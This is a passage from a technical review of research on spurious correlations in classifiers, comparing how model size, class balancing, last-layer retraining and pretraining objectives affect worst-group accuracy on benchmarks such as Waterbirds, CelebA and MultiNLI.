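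The experiments used four tasks. The first two were Waterbirds and detecting blond hair in CelebA. The third was detecting lipstick in CelebA, with earrings as the spurious feature. The fourth was MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its spurious features are negation words such as "never", which are a spurious sign of contradiction.

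Larger pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than ResNet-18, though it is unclear whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. Size made no real difference on either CelebA task, and it made no difference on any task when the networks started from random weights.

The study's most useful result is that greater model size helped pretrained networks but not those trained from scratch. If the benefit came from spare capacity during fine-tuning, the networks trained from scratch should have improved too. More likely, a larger network learns better features in pretraining, and these help more on a task about birds than on one about hair. This explanation would also fit the other evidence that backbone choice matters less on CelebA.

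Pham and colleagues trained until accuracy on the training data was at or near 100%, so they mostly compared networks that were already large enough to fit the data with even larger ones. In the 2020 study, the best networks were too small to fit their training data, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell once networks were large enough to do so. Pham and colleagues repeated those experiments over a range of sizes that included this threshold, using empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead of the reweighted loss, and WGA did not fall. On Waterbirds, it rose with the number of random features and then levelled off at around 50%.

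The benefit of size is also small compared with that of a mitigation method. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for their own ERM training, compared with a published 84.6% for group DRO.

### Size and class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues think these results understate how well larger models perform, because Pham and colleagues left the classes unbalanced. LaBonte and colleagues balanced them in four ways: subsetting, which discards examples of the larger class; upsampling, which draws the smaller class more often; upweighting, which multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes; and mixture balancing, which combines subsetting with upsampling and worked best on Waterbirds.

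Upweighting is equivalent to upsampling on average, and on CelebA it led to the same collapse during training. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one. LaBonte and colleagues made 20 passes through the data. If each pass has as many draws as there are images, upsampling would show the network each blond person, including the few men, about 67 times over those passes and each non-blond person about 12 times. They found that by the end of training, WGA was no better than with ordinary ERM. The 2020 theory predicts the same for linear models, in which the weights on the loss stop mattering once the model fits all the training data. Nobody has shown that this is the cause in deep networks.

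To test the effect of model size, they fine-tuned six ConvNeXt-V2 networks and five BERT models. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to detect toxicity, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The paper plots most of its results by size without stating the numbers, but *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, gives some of them.

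| Dataset | Class ratio | Backbones (parameters) | WGA as size increases, with suitable balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.31 to 1 | ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4M to 87.7M) | Rises from 69.2% to 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.71 to 1 | ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4M to 87.7M) | Rises, even among networks that fit all the training data |
| CivilComments | 7.85 to 1 | BERT (4.4M to 109M) | Rises by up to 12 points between the third-smallest BERT and the largest, but dips slightly once BERT fits all the training data |
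| MultiNLI | Equal | BERT (4.4M to 109M) | Rises steeply; no BERT fits all the training data |

Among models that did not fit all their training data, the largest gain in worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 40 points. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind of balancing, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew. Zhang reports drops of more than 10 points in some cases on unbalanced data, and the worst declines were on CivilComments. Three Swin transformers, with 29 to 88 million parameters, followed the same pattern as ConvNeXt-V2 on the image tasks.

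The pretrained ResNets of Pham and colleagues improved with size on Waterbirds without any balancing, so LaBonte and colleagues' conclusion that size helps only in combination with suitable balancing is too strong. When LaBonte and colleagues reran the ResNet series with their own training settings, balancing made the trend with size on Waterbirds much more favourable. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but left the trend with size as flat as before. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did improve on CelebA, so the benefit of size also depends on the backbone family or its pretraining recipe. MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, is the one benchmark on which both studies found clear gains from size without rebalancing.

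### Which differences explain the disagreement

The choice of loss explains most of the conflict between the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues and the study by Pham and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models with ERM and with reweighting, and increasing model size was harmful only with reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as one about ERM on unbalanced classes, which makes the two studies seem to disagree more than they do.

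Pretraining explains why larger models did better in Pham and colleagues' experiments, rather than merely no worse, but they tested this only under ERM. None of these studies varied the size of a pretrained backbone while reweighting the groups, so it is unknown whether a pretrained ResNet-152 would lose as much by memorizing exceptions as a ResNet-10 trained from scratch. Zhang's thesis gives a partial answer, since the WGA of a pretrained ResNet-50 dropped sharply as it trained on CelebA with upsampled or upweighted groups. Pretraining evidently does not prevent the problem, but Zhang did not test whether it is worse in larger networks.

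LaBonte and colleagues tested class balance directly by changing the balancing method while keeping the backbones and training settings fixed. They did not vary stopping time. They trained every model to completion, using about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, and noted that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. The wrong balancing method might therefore hurt performance less in a comparison of model sizes that used early stopping.

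Sagawa and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried a strong weight penalty, which also keeps a network from fitting every example. The penalty made large reweighted models much better on both image tasks. Larger models then seemed to do better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, but the best model on CelebA was still a small one.

Pham and colleagues also did not separate the effects of model size and pretraining quality. Larger pretrained ResNets are usually better ImageNet classifiers, and they did not compare large and small backbones of equal ImageNet accuracy. The distinction matters most when a backbone gets little or no downstream training, as in zero-shot vision-language models, because size can then affect results only through what the backbone learned in pretraining.

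## Comparisons that train only the final layer

Fine-tuning changes the backbone, so differences between fine-tuned classifiers reflect both what each backbone learned in pretraining and how well the fine-tuning suited it. Researchers can separate the two by freezing the backbone and training only the head. Each image's feature vector then stays the same during training, so the classifier can use only features the backbone learned in pretraining. Fitting a linear head also involves fewer settings than fine-tuning a network, but those settings can still change the results a great deal.

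The result depends on the images used to train the head. A biased head is trained on data that contain the spurious correlation, so its worst-group accuracy (WGA), like base WGA, depends partly on how prominent the spurious feature is. A balanced head is trained on data in which the background does not predict the bird, so its WGA, like DFR WGA, depends mostly on how well a linear layer can classify the bird from the features.

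Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, derive a formula that makes the difference precise. They analyse linear regression on frozen features that contain all the core information. The labels are noisy, and a minority of the examples break the usual pattern. As the number of examples and the number of core features grow in proportion, the expected squared error beyond the label noise approaches

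$$\sigma_y^2\,\gamma\left(p+\frac{(\eta_{\text{test}}-\eta_{\text{train}})^2\,\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

Here σ_y² is the variance of the label noise, γ is the number of core features per training example, and the two ηs are the minority's shares of the test and training data. The other quantities depend on the backbone. The number p is larger when the backbone spreads the difference between typical and atypical images over more dimensions, and the ratio ‖μ‖²/σ_ξ² is larger when the majority and minority images are further apart in those dimensions.

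If the training and test data are both balanced, the second term is zero and backbones differ only in p. If the minority makes up 5% of the training data, the separation also affects the result. A backbone with a small p and a large separation could therefore do better than another when the final layer is trained on balanced data, but worse when it is trained on biased data. The formula doesn't cover backbones that lack some of the core information.

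### Accuracy and WGA across 78 models

Izmailov and colleagues used deep feature reweighting (DFR) to compare backbones. They fine-tuned each backbone with ERM and measured its accuracy, then replaced the head using DFR and measured accuracy again. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on each of two datasets whose images look very different from ImageNet photographs. The backbones ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to ConvNeXt XLarge and ViT-Huge, and some had self-supervised pretraining. These accuracies reflect the features after fine-tuning, but the study also includes a test with frozen backbones.

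FMOW, one of the two additional datasets, contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Its groups are five world regions, and Africa and Oceania each supply only 2% of the training images. The other dataset contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most X-rays of affected patients show a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain. Because few patients have the condition, Izmailov and colleagues used AUC instead of accuracy on this dataset. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one. They computed it separately for patients with and without a drain and reported the lower value.

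On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR WGA) rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, the average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data. The same models scored best on both measures. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, reached a DFR WGA of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

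Base WGA was much less consistently related to accuracy. It rose linearly with accuracy on the satellite images and roughly linearly on the X-rays. But many of the Waterbirds models had a base WGA near 20%, and among these models WGA had little relation to accuracy. The best CelebA models formed a similar cluster between 40% and 50%. The highest base WGA on CelebA, 51%, came from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which had an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower base WGA.

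A model's base and DFR scores come from the same features, so the irregularity must come from the original heads. Some training choices affect the head far more than the features. When Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA without weight decay, its base WGA was about five points below that of the best weight-decay setting, but its DFR WGA was the highest of any setting. Training length also had little effect on the features. Five passes through the data gave near-optimal DFR WGA on every dataset, and longer training did not lower it, even where it lowered base WGA.

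The study's results for ResNet-50, the usual backbone in this field, show the gain from a new final layer and the further gain from a better backbone.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, base WGA | ResNet-50, DFR WGA | Best reported backbone, DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 97.2% (ConvNeXt Large) |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 92.2% (ConvNeXt Large) |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 50.6% (ConvNeXt Small) |

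On CelebA, retraining the head added 45 points, while using the better backbone added less than three. On the satellite images, the two changes contributed about equally. However, the satellite result overstates the new head's contribution, because retraining also adapted the head to newer images. The new head was trained on images from 2016 and 2017, the same period as the test images, while the original training set is older.

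The X-rays are the exception to the linear relation, probably because of how Izmailov and colleagues had to apply DFR there. The dataset has no unaffected patients with a chest drain, so they could not build a balanced sample. They fitted the new heads to all the validation data instead, and these heads often did no better than the original ones. For the default backbone, a DenseNet-121, the new head raised worst-group AUC only from 68.8% to 71.6%. The exception is therefore weak evidence about whether accurate models have better features for X-rays.

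The linear relation is a correlation across models that differ in pretraining data, objective, architecture and size at once, so it cannot show which of these matters. Someone who has balanced data for a new head can still use it to choose a backbone by ordinary validation accuracy. Without such data, accuracy may be a poor guide, since on CelebA, the backbone with the best base WGA was not the most accurate.

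### Frozen backbones before and after downstream training

Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR to the original downloaded backbones to measure how much fine-tuning contributed. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on the dataset reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with DFR, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. The real gain may be smaller, since the fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 91.1% over three runs in the same study. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, improved from 94.0% to 94.3% with fine-tuning.

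Almost all of the bird information that DFR uses on Waterbirds was therefore already in the backbone. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a training method learns good features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on pretraining, which is almost an advantage for comparing backbones, but the overlap between its birds and ImageNet-21k classes remains a problem.

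Fine-tuning helped every model on the other image datasets. On CelebA, the best frozen backbone mentioned, ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached 88.3%, while the best fine-tuned model reached 92.2%. Pretraining on general photographs evidently provides most of the features a linear head needs to recognize blond hair, but a smaller share than it provides for birds.

The effect is much larger for text. On MultiNLI, where guessing among three classes gives 33%, DFR on a frozen BERT-Base reached only 37.4%, and fine-tuning raised this to 73.8%. The corresponding figures for DeBERTa-Large, a newer language model, were 61.8% and 84.8%. A head-only comparison would thus have substantially understated both models' performance after fine-tuning, although it would still have ranked DeBERTa-Large above BERT-Base.

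Fine-tuning can also make features worse. With MixUp, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, a ResNet-50 reached a DFR WGA of about 30% on the satellite images, compared with 42% without augmentation. This drop of about 12 points is larger than the best backbone's nine-point lead over ResNet-50 on the same dataset. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blending makes such detailed images too hard to learn from.

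### Decoding the spurious feature

A backbone might support a high WGA because it represents the bird well or because it hardly represents the background. To test the second possibility, Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to predict the spurious feature, such as the background or the person's gender. They trained a linear head on balanced data and measured its accuracy on the worst group.

Fine-tuned ResNet-50 features contained a lot of information about the background. A head trained to classify land or water scored 91.4% on its worst group, almost the same as the 91.1% that DFR scored when classifying the birds. One feature vector can therefore contain both kinds of information, and a head trained on balanced data can use the bird information even if the background information is still there.

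Fine-tuning on biased data does not necessarily make the spurious feature easier to decode. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, it had no consistent effect. On CelebA, it made gender harder to decode from many of the models, even though gender helps to predict the label in the training data. This may be because fine-tuning specializes the features for hair at the expense of the rest of the face, but the experiment did not test this.

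On MultiNLI, fine-tuning made both the core feature and the spurious negation words easier to decode. Of the four language models, fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large had the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) after DFR, 84.8%, and the lowest score for decoding negation, 68.3%. BERT-Base had a WGA of 73.8% and a decoding score of 83.6%. With only four models, this is weak evidence that better backbones represent spurious features less clearly, and the image results do not generally support it.

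### Biased heads on frozen backbones

DFR needs data with group labels, which most users don't have. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested how well a good backbone can perform without group labels. They froze backbones from 18 architectures and trained linear heads on the ordinary Waterbirds training set with ERM. The architectures were ResNets, vision transformers and RegNetYs, a newer family of convolutional networks.

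Mehta and colleagues tested some backbones pretrained on ImageNet, some pretrained on SWAG, a much larger collection of images labeled with hashtags, and some pretrained on SWAG and then trained further on ImageNet. The table gives the WGA of every architecture they tested with SWAG. The number in a RegNetY's name indicates how much computation it needs per image, and the transformers come in base (B), large (L) and huge (H) sizes.

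| Architecture | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY 128GF | not tested | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |

Pretraining on SWAG instead of ImageNet added 10 to 16 points for each of the four architectures tested with both. These comparisons hold the architecture fixed, but SWAG uses hashtags where ImageNet uses curated labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of images. Further training on ImageNet added two to three points for most backbones and eight for the two largest transformers.

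Backbone size affected WGA much less after ImageNet pretraining than after SWAG pretraining. Among the ImageNet backbones, ResNet-50 had the highest WGA at 69.7%, while ResNet-152 had 67.1%. RegNetY 32GF scored no better than RegNetY 800MF, which needs a fortieth of the computation. After SWAG pretraining, WGA rose with every increase in size, and with the additional ImageNet training the huge transformer scored 12 points higher than the base one. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining in fine-tuned transformers.

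Patch size had a surprisingly large effect. Transformers that cut the image into patches 16 pixels wide beat those of the same size with 32-pixel patches by 7.5 points (base) and 7.0 points (large). Going from the base to the large transformer gained less than two points at either patch size. A plausible reason for the patch-size effect is that larger patches blur the bird's details, but no experiment tested this.

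Mehta and colleagues conclude that large transformers do better than large convolutional networks. Their main evidence is that ViT-H/14 beat RegNetY 128GF by 2.7 points after the combined pretraining, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 2.0 points over three runs. After SWAG pretraining alone, RegNetY led by 2.3 points. Their results are much stronger evidence that pretraining matters than that architecture does.

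Their title also overstates the results. With ViT-H/14, their method reaches 90.1%, slightly above the 89.2% they quote for group DRO, but the group DRO figure comes from a ResNet-50, on which their method reaches 69.7%. The method also still uses group labels for tuning. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each backbone and kept the one with the best WGA, which requires group labels on the validation set.

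### The same features with biased and balanced heads

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained biased and balanced heads on three frozen backbones: an ImageNet ResNet-50, a RegNetY pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a transformer with self-supervised pretraining. They trained the biased heads on the ordinary Waterbirds training set. For the balanced heads, they used the test set, where half the birds of each type appear on each background. They split it into five parts and repeatedly trained on four and tested on the fifth.

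| Backbone | Biased head | Balanced head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.9% | 22.7 |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 94.1% | 10.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 88.5% | 94.6% | 6.1 |

DINOv2 leads ResNet-50 by 28 points with biased heads and by 12 with balanced heads. More than half of the 28-point lead therefore comes from DINOv2 being harmed less by the biased training data, and the rest from how well a linear head can recognize birds from its features. DINOv2 leads RegNetY by five points with biased heads but by only half a point with balanced ones, which is well within measurement error. A comparison that used only DFR would have shown no clear difference between these two, although a user with no balanced data would do better with DINOv2.

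Darbinyan and colleagues then estimated how strongly each feature responded to pixels on the bird and to pixels on the background, and kept only the features most focused on the bird. Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features raised its biased-head WGA from 60.2% to 67.7%, and keeping 350 of RegNetY's features raised its WGA from 83.5% to 88.0%. For DINOv2, keeping 100 features lowered WGA to 79.8%, and keeping nearly all of them made no real difference.

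This is probably because DINOv2 mixes bird and background within its individual features. A classifier can evidently be robust even if its backbone doesn't have separate features for the two. To check that the separation in ResNet-50 and RegNetY was real, Darbinyan and colleagues randomly rotated the feature space before selecting features. This mixes the features together, and it removed all of the benefit of selecting features for ResNet-50 and part of it for RegNetY.

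They also used group labels to train a linear transformation that splits each vector into a part about the bird, a part about the background and a remainder. Heads trained on the bird part alone, after further compression to 20 dimensions, reached 81.7% for ResNet-50, 90.4% for RegNetY and 94.0% for DINOv2, close to the scores of the balanced heads. A linear transformation followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear head on the original features, so every backbone's features allowed a better linear head than the one ordinary training on the biased data found.

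The harm from biased data also depends on how often the spurious feature is wrong. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) overlaid a texture on each CIFAR-10 image and varied how often the texture matched the class. They trained heads on raw pixels and on six frozen backbones, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They then tested the heads on images whose texture belonged to a different class.

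When the texture matched the class only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes, the heads classified 56.9% of these images correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 44.9% when the texture matched 75% of the time, and to 11.4% when it always matched, in which case the heads chose the texture's class 85.5% of the time. Even one exception in four evidently protects a linear head considerably. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the pattern held over a thousandfold range of penalty strengths. The main results are averages over backbones, so they don't show which backbones lead to the least reliance on texture.

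### Whether the fitting method changes the ranking

Three of these studies measured a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and their four results differ by 28 points.

| Study | Data for the head | Fitting method | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darbinyan and colleagues | Biased training set | Logistic regression without a penalty | 60.2% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Biased training set | 20 passes in small batches; settings chosen by WGA | 69.7% |
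| Darbinyan and colleagues | Four fifths of the test set, balanced backgrounds | Logistic regression without a penalty | 82.9% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 532 validation images, four equal groups | DFR, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features | 88.2% |

That range is as large as the gap between ResNet-50 and DINOv2 when their biased heads are fitted in the same way, so scores from different studies cannot be combined into a single ranking of backbones. The studies may also have used slightly different versions of the ResNet-50 weights, but this is unlikely to explain most of the range.

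Darbinyan and colleagues call their balanced-head score an upper bound, but it applies only to their way of fitting the head. In the last two rows, Izmailov and colleagues beat it by five points with far fewer images. Two differences probably explain the gap. DFR balances the bird types as well as the backgrounds, while the test set has 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird. DFR also penalizes large weights, which matters when a head has 2,048 features to fit.

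The two rows with biased data differ by nearly ten points. Darbinyan and colleagues warn that training a head in small steps can lead to drastically different solutions from theirs, some with higher WGA, especially if training stops early. Mehta and colleagues trained their heads this way for a fixed 20 passes and also selected the settings by WGA. The RegNetY used in both studies, apparently the 128GF version, gained less from Mehta and colleagues' method, reaching 87.4% compared with 83.5%. The fitting method thus mattered more for the weaker backbone, and Mehta and colleagues' method narrowed the gap between the two backbones without reversing their order.

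Whitening the features before fitting removes a linear head's bias toward high-variance directions and can have an even larger effect. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on two image backbones, ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and on the language models BERT and DeBERTa. They fine-tuned all four on the biased data before fitting the new heads, so the experiment does not measure the original pretrained features.

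With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, whitening raised WGA by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization, which scales each feature to unit variance but keeps the correlations between features. Standardization, which many people apply routinely before fitting a linear model, therefore lowered WGA by about ten points. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but it made no significant difference for BERT on MultiNLI, possibly because the negation words there are not among the high-variance features.

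Whitening before DFR also helped on Waterbirds, though perhaps only because balanced data were scarce. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the usual version, so each balanced sample contained 52 images instead of 532. On CelebA, where the smallest validation group has 182 people, whitening did not significantly improve DFR.

None of this changed the order of the two image backbones, as far as the published comparisons show. The DINO transformer gave similar results to ResNet-50, except that standardization and whitening performed about equally well on CelebA. If whitening helps most backbones by a similar amount, it will raise their scores without changing their order. Two backbones are too few to tell whether it does, and a test on frozen backbones with very different variance patterns would be more informative.

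Liu and colleagues provide broader evidence about ranking, almost as a by-product. They trained heads on five frozen backbones: ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16, a self-supervised transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets with spurious features, and varied both the amount of data and the minority's share of it. Their main results include a pair of backbones only if the same one was more accurate under all these conditions, which was true of 35 of the 40 combinations of pair and dataset.

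On Waterbirds, the only pair to fail this test was CLIP ViT-B/32 and ResNet-18. Three of the other four failures were on BFFHQ, a dataset of faces in which age and gender are correlated. The test sets for Waterbirds and BFFHQ have groups of equal size, so the average accuracy used for this ranking counts minority groups as much as the others. It is still not WGA, which Liu and colleagues do not report separately for each backbone.

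In their main experiment, a head on a weaker backbone (the teacher) was trained on correctly labelled images and then labelled new images to train a head on a stronger backbone (the student). When the teacher's training data was balanced, raising the minority groups' share of the new images from zero to half increased the student's lead over the teacher in WGA for all ten teacher-student pairs on Waterbirds. When only 5% of the teacher's data came from minority groups, balancing the new images reduced that lead for eight of the ten pairs, probably because a biased teacher mislabels many minority images, so adding more of them also adds more wrong labels.

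Liu and colleagues partly repaired this without changing either backbone. They retrained the student's head on the images the student classified most confidently, using a loss that gives less weight to labels the model assigns very low probability. On Waterbirds, this improved WGA by an average of 21% relative to the student's earlier score.

The clearest change in ranking was on CelebA in the 78-model study. A ResNet-101 had the best base WGA, but the ConvNeXts did best after DFR, even though DFR does not change a backbone's features. In the other comparisons, changing the data or the fitting method mostly changed the size of the gaps, and backbones changed places only when they were already close. A user can probably trust the ranking between an ImageNet ResNet-50 and DINOv2, but would do better to decide how to train the head before choosing between DINOv2 and a large RegNetY.

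DINOv2 is also the newest self-supervised backbone in these studies. None of them tested its successor, DINOv3, or SigLIP 2, a family of models trained on images and text and released after DINOv2.

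## Experiments that change only the pretraining

DINOv2 beat an ImageNet ResNet-50 by 28 points with biased heads, but the comparison cannot show why because the two backbones differ in architecture, objective, data (142 million unlabelled images against 1.3 million labelled ones) and training recipe, including training length and data augmentation.

Adding more public backbones to the comparison is of limited help, because objective, architecture and pretraining data tend to vary together. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 well-known backbones, of which 24 were trained on captioned images, 11 with labels and 12 with self-supervision. They were pretrained on seven datasets, and only ImageNet-1k was used with more than one kind of objective. ResNet-50 is the only architecture in the set with both supervised and self-supervised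 versions trained on ImageNet-1k, so only three of the 47 backbones (one supervised ResNet-50 and two self-supervised ones) allow a comparison of objectives with the architecture and images held fixed.

To separate the factors, researchers have to keep the architecture fixed and change one part of the pretraining. They often have to pretrain the network themselves, which takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use a ResNet-50 or a network of similar size.

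### Supervised and self-supervised objectives

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned the same ResNet-50 from five sets of starting weights. One set was random, and the other four came from pretraining on ImageNet-1k, one with labels and three with the self-supervised methods SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO. All three methods alter copies of a picture, for example by cropping and recolouring them, and train the network to give the copies similar features. SimCLR also pushes the features of different pictures apart, Barlow Twins penalizes features that duplicate each other, and DINO trains the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself.

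Supervised pretraining gave the best results, with the self-supervised methods close behind. Random weights came last, by a wide margin on Waterbirds and the satellite images and by a much smaller one on CelebA. CelebA's training set is probably large enough for a model to learn from scratch most of the features it needs to tell two classes apart, while the satellite dataset has about half as many images for 62 classes.

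Izmailov and colleagues ran a related test on the language model BERT, changing the pretraining text but not the objective. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a BERT pretrained on English Wikipedia and books had a DFR WGA of 73.8%, and one pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages had 72%. A BERT with random starting weights reached only 45.4%. Negation words, the spurious feature, were easier to decode from this network than from the pretrained ones (94.9% compared with about 84%). Without pretraining, BERT evidently learned the easy cue from the downstream data but not much of the harder task.

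In both experiments, having some pretraining mattered far more than which kind, but the pretraining data was unrelated to the downstream benchmark. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the backbone learns from images that already contain the spurious correlation. They trained ResNet-18s (ResNet-50s for CelebA) from random weights on the biased images of five benchmarks, using labels, SimCLR, or SimSiam, which resembles SimCLR but does not push the representations of different images apart. They then froze the features and trained a linear head on balanced data. The table gives the WGA.

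| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | SimCLR | SimSiam | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 76.7% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | Two sets of digits | Colour of the digit | 81.7% | 80.7% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 45.5% | 42.3% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of object | Coloured lines | 36.5% | 43.4% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 43.8% | 48.3% | 41.1% |

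Supervised features scored highest on four of the five datasets, sometimes by a very large margin. The exception was Waterbirds, where no method learned to recognize the birds. All three scores were below the 50% expected from guessing, and the average accuracy of the self-supervised features was about 50%. A few thousand images are too few to learn to recognize birds from scratch, so this row provides little evidence about the effect of the pretraining objective.

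The other rows overstate how much supervision helps a general-purpose backbone, because the supervised networks had trained on the same labels that the head later had to predict. Hamidieh and colleagues themselves call this advantage unfair. A backbone from a public library has usually trained on other labels or on none.

They also tested ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, again with frozen features and a new linear head. Here the order depends on the dataset.

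| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% |
| MetaShift | 83.1% | 79.7% | 69.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 85.4% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 79.4% | 87.2% | 84.4% |

One explanation is the overlap between the pretraining labels and the task. ImageNet-1k has classes for dozens of birds and more than a hundred breeds of dog, so supervised training on it favours features that distinguish such animals. It has no classes for hair colour, so training on its labels may cause a network to discard that information. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use the labels, so they cannot have this effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits all four rows. It may also be consistent with the fine-tuning results of Izmailov and colleagues, in which supervised pretraining did better even on CelebA, because fine-tuning on so many faces can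 restore features that a frozen backbone lacks.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, concluded more broadly in favour of training without labels, finding that features learned this way generalized better than supervised ones under a wide variety of distribution shifts. They compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones and with autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct their input. Their tests covered synthetic and realistic shifts, including versions of existing datasets in which they could adjust the size of the shift. They had expected the result, reasoning that an objective that depends on the input is less tied to whatever happens to predict the target.

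In an earlier version, *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?*, Shi, Daunhawer and colleagues (2022) trained the linear head on data from the shifted distribution so that the head's own bias would not count against the backbone. Others use DFR for the same reason. With such heads, they found self-supervised networks consistently more robust than both autoencoders and supervised networks.

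The CelebA result for frozen ImageNet backbones agrees with the findings of Shi and colleagues, but the Waterbirds and MetaShift results do not. The claim that self-supervised features are more robust is therefore too general to use as a rule for choosing a backbone, at least for benchmarks with labelled spurious features.

### How cropping can favour the background

Self-supervised training has its own weakness, which comes from the altered copies. If the program crops a picture of a duck on a lake twice and one crop misses the duck, the two crops have only the lake in common, but the training objective still rewards the network for matching them.

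Hamidieh and colleagues analysed this with a simplified model that has two types of bird, two backgrounds and four groups of equal size. Take two images at random and ask how likely they are to arise as altered copies of one original. Call this likelihood b if the images share both bird type and background, s if they share only the background, c if they share only the bird type, and n if they share neither. Assume that b is the largest and n the smallest. In the features that minimize a contrastive loss (a loss of the kind SimCLR uses), the background and the bird type then take the values

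$$\text{background}=\pm\sqrt{b+s-c-n},\qquad \text{bird type}=\pm\sqrt{b+c-s-n}$$

If cropping and recolouring destroy the bird more often than the background, s is larger than c, and the background varies more than the bird type does. A linear head trained on biased data is then pushed towards using the background, because high-variance features need smaller weights, as Holstege and colleagues showed. This happens even though the pretraining groups are equal in size.

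To test whether s exceeds c, they trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to tell pairs of groups apart, then tested them on altered images. On Waterbirds, the classifiers confused different birds on the same background 25.3% of the time, but the same type of bird on different backgrounds only 11.2% of the time. The order was the same on the other three datasets they measured, although the two figures were close on MetaShift (16.3% and 13.6%). The measurement depends on CLIP. If CLIP's features distinguish backgrounds more reliably than birds before any alteration, the gap would overstate the effect of the alterations.

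Izmailov and colleagues may have seen the same problem in fine-tuning. Erasing random rectangles from the training images lowered DFR WGA on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

Balancing the pretraining images did not reliably improve WGA, as expected if the altered copies are at fault. Hamidieh and colleagues equalized group sizes before SimSiam training, either by repeating images from small groups or by discarding images from large ones. Repeating images raised WGA on CelebA by 4.1 points but lowered it on Spurious CIFAR-10 by 19.4. Discarding images made almost no difference on CelebA and lowered WGA on Spurious CIFAR-10 by 14.4 points.

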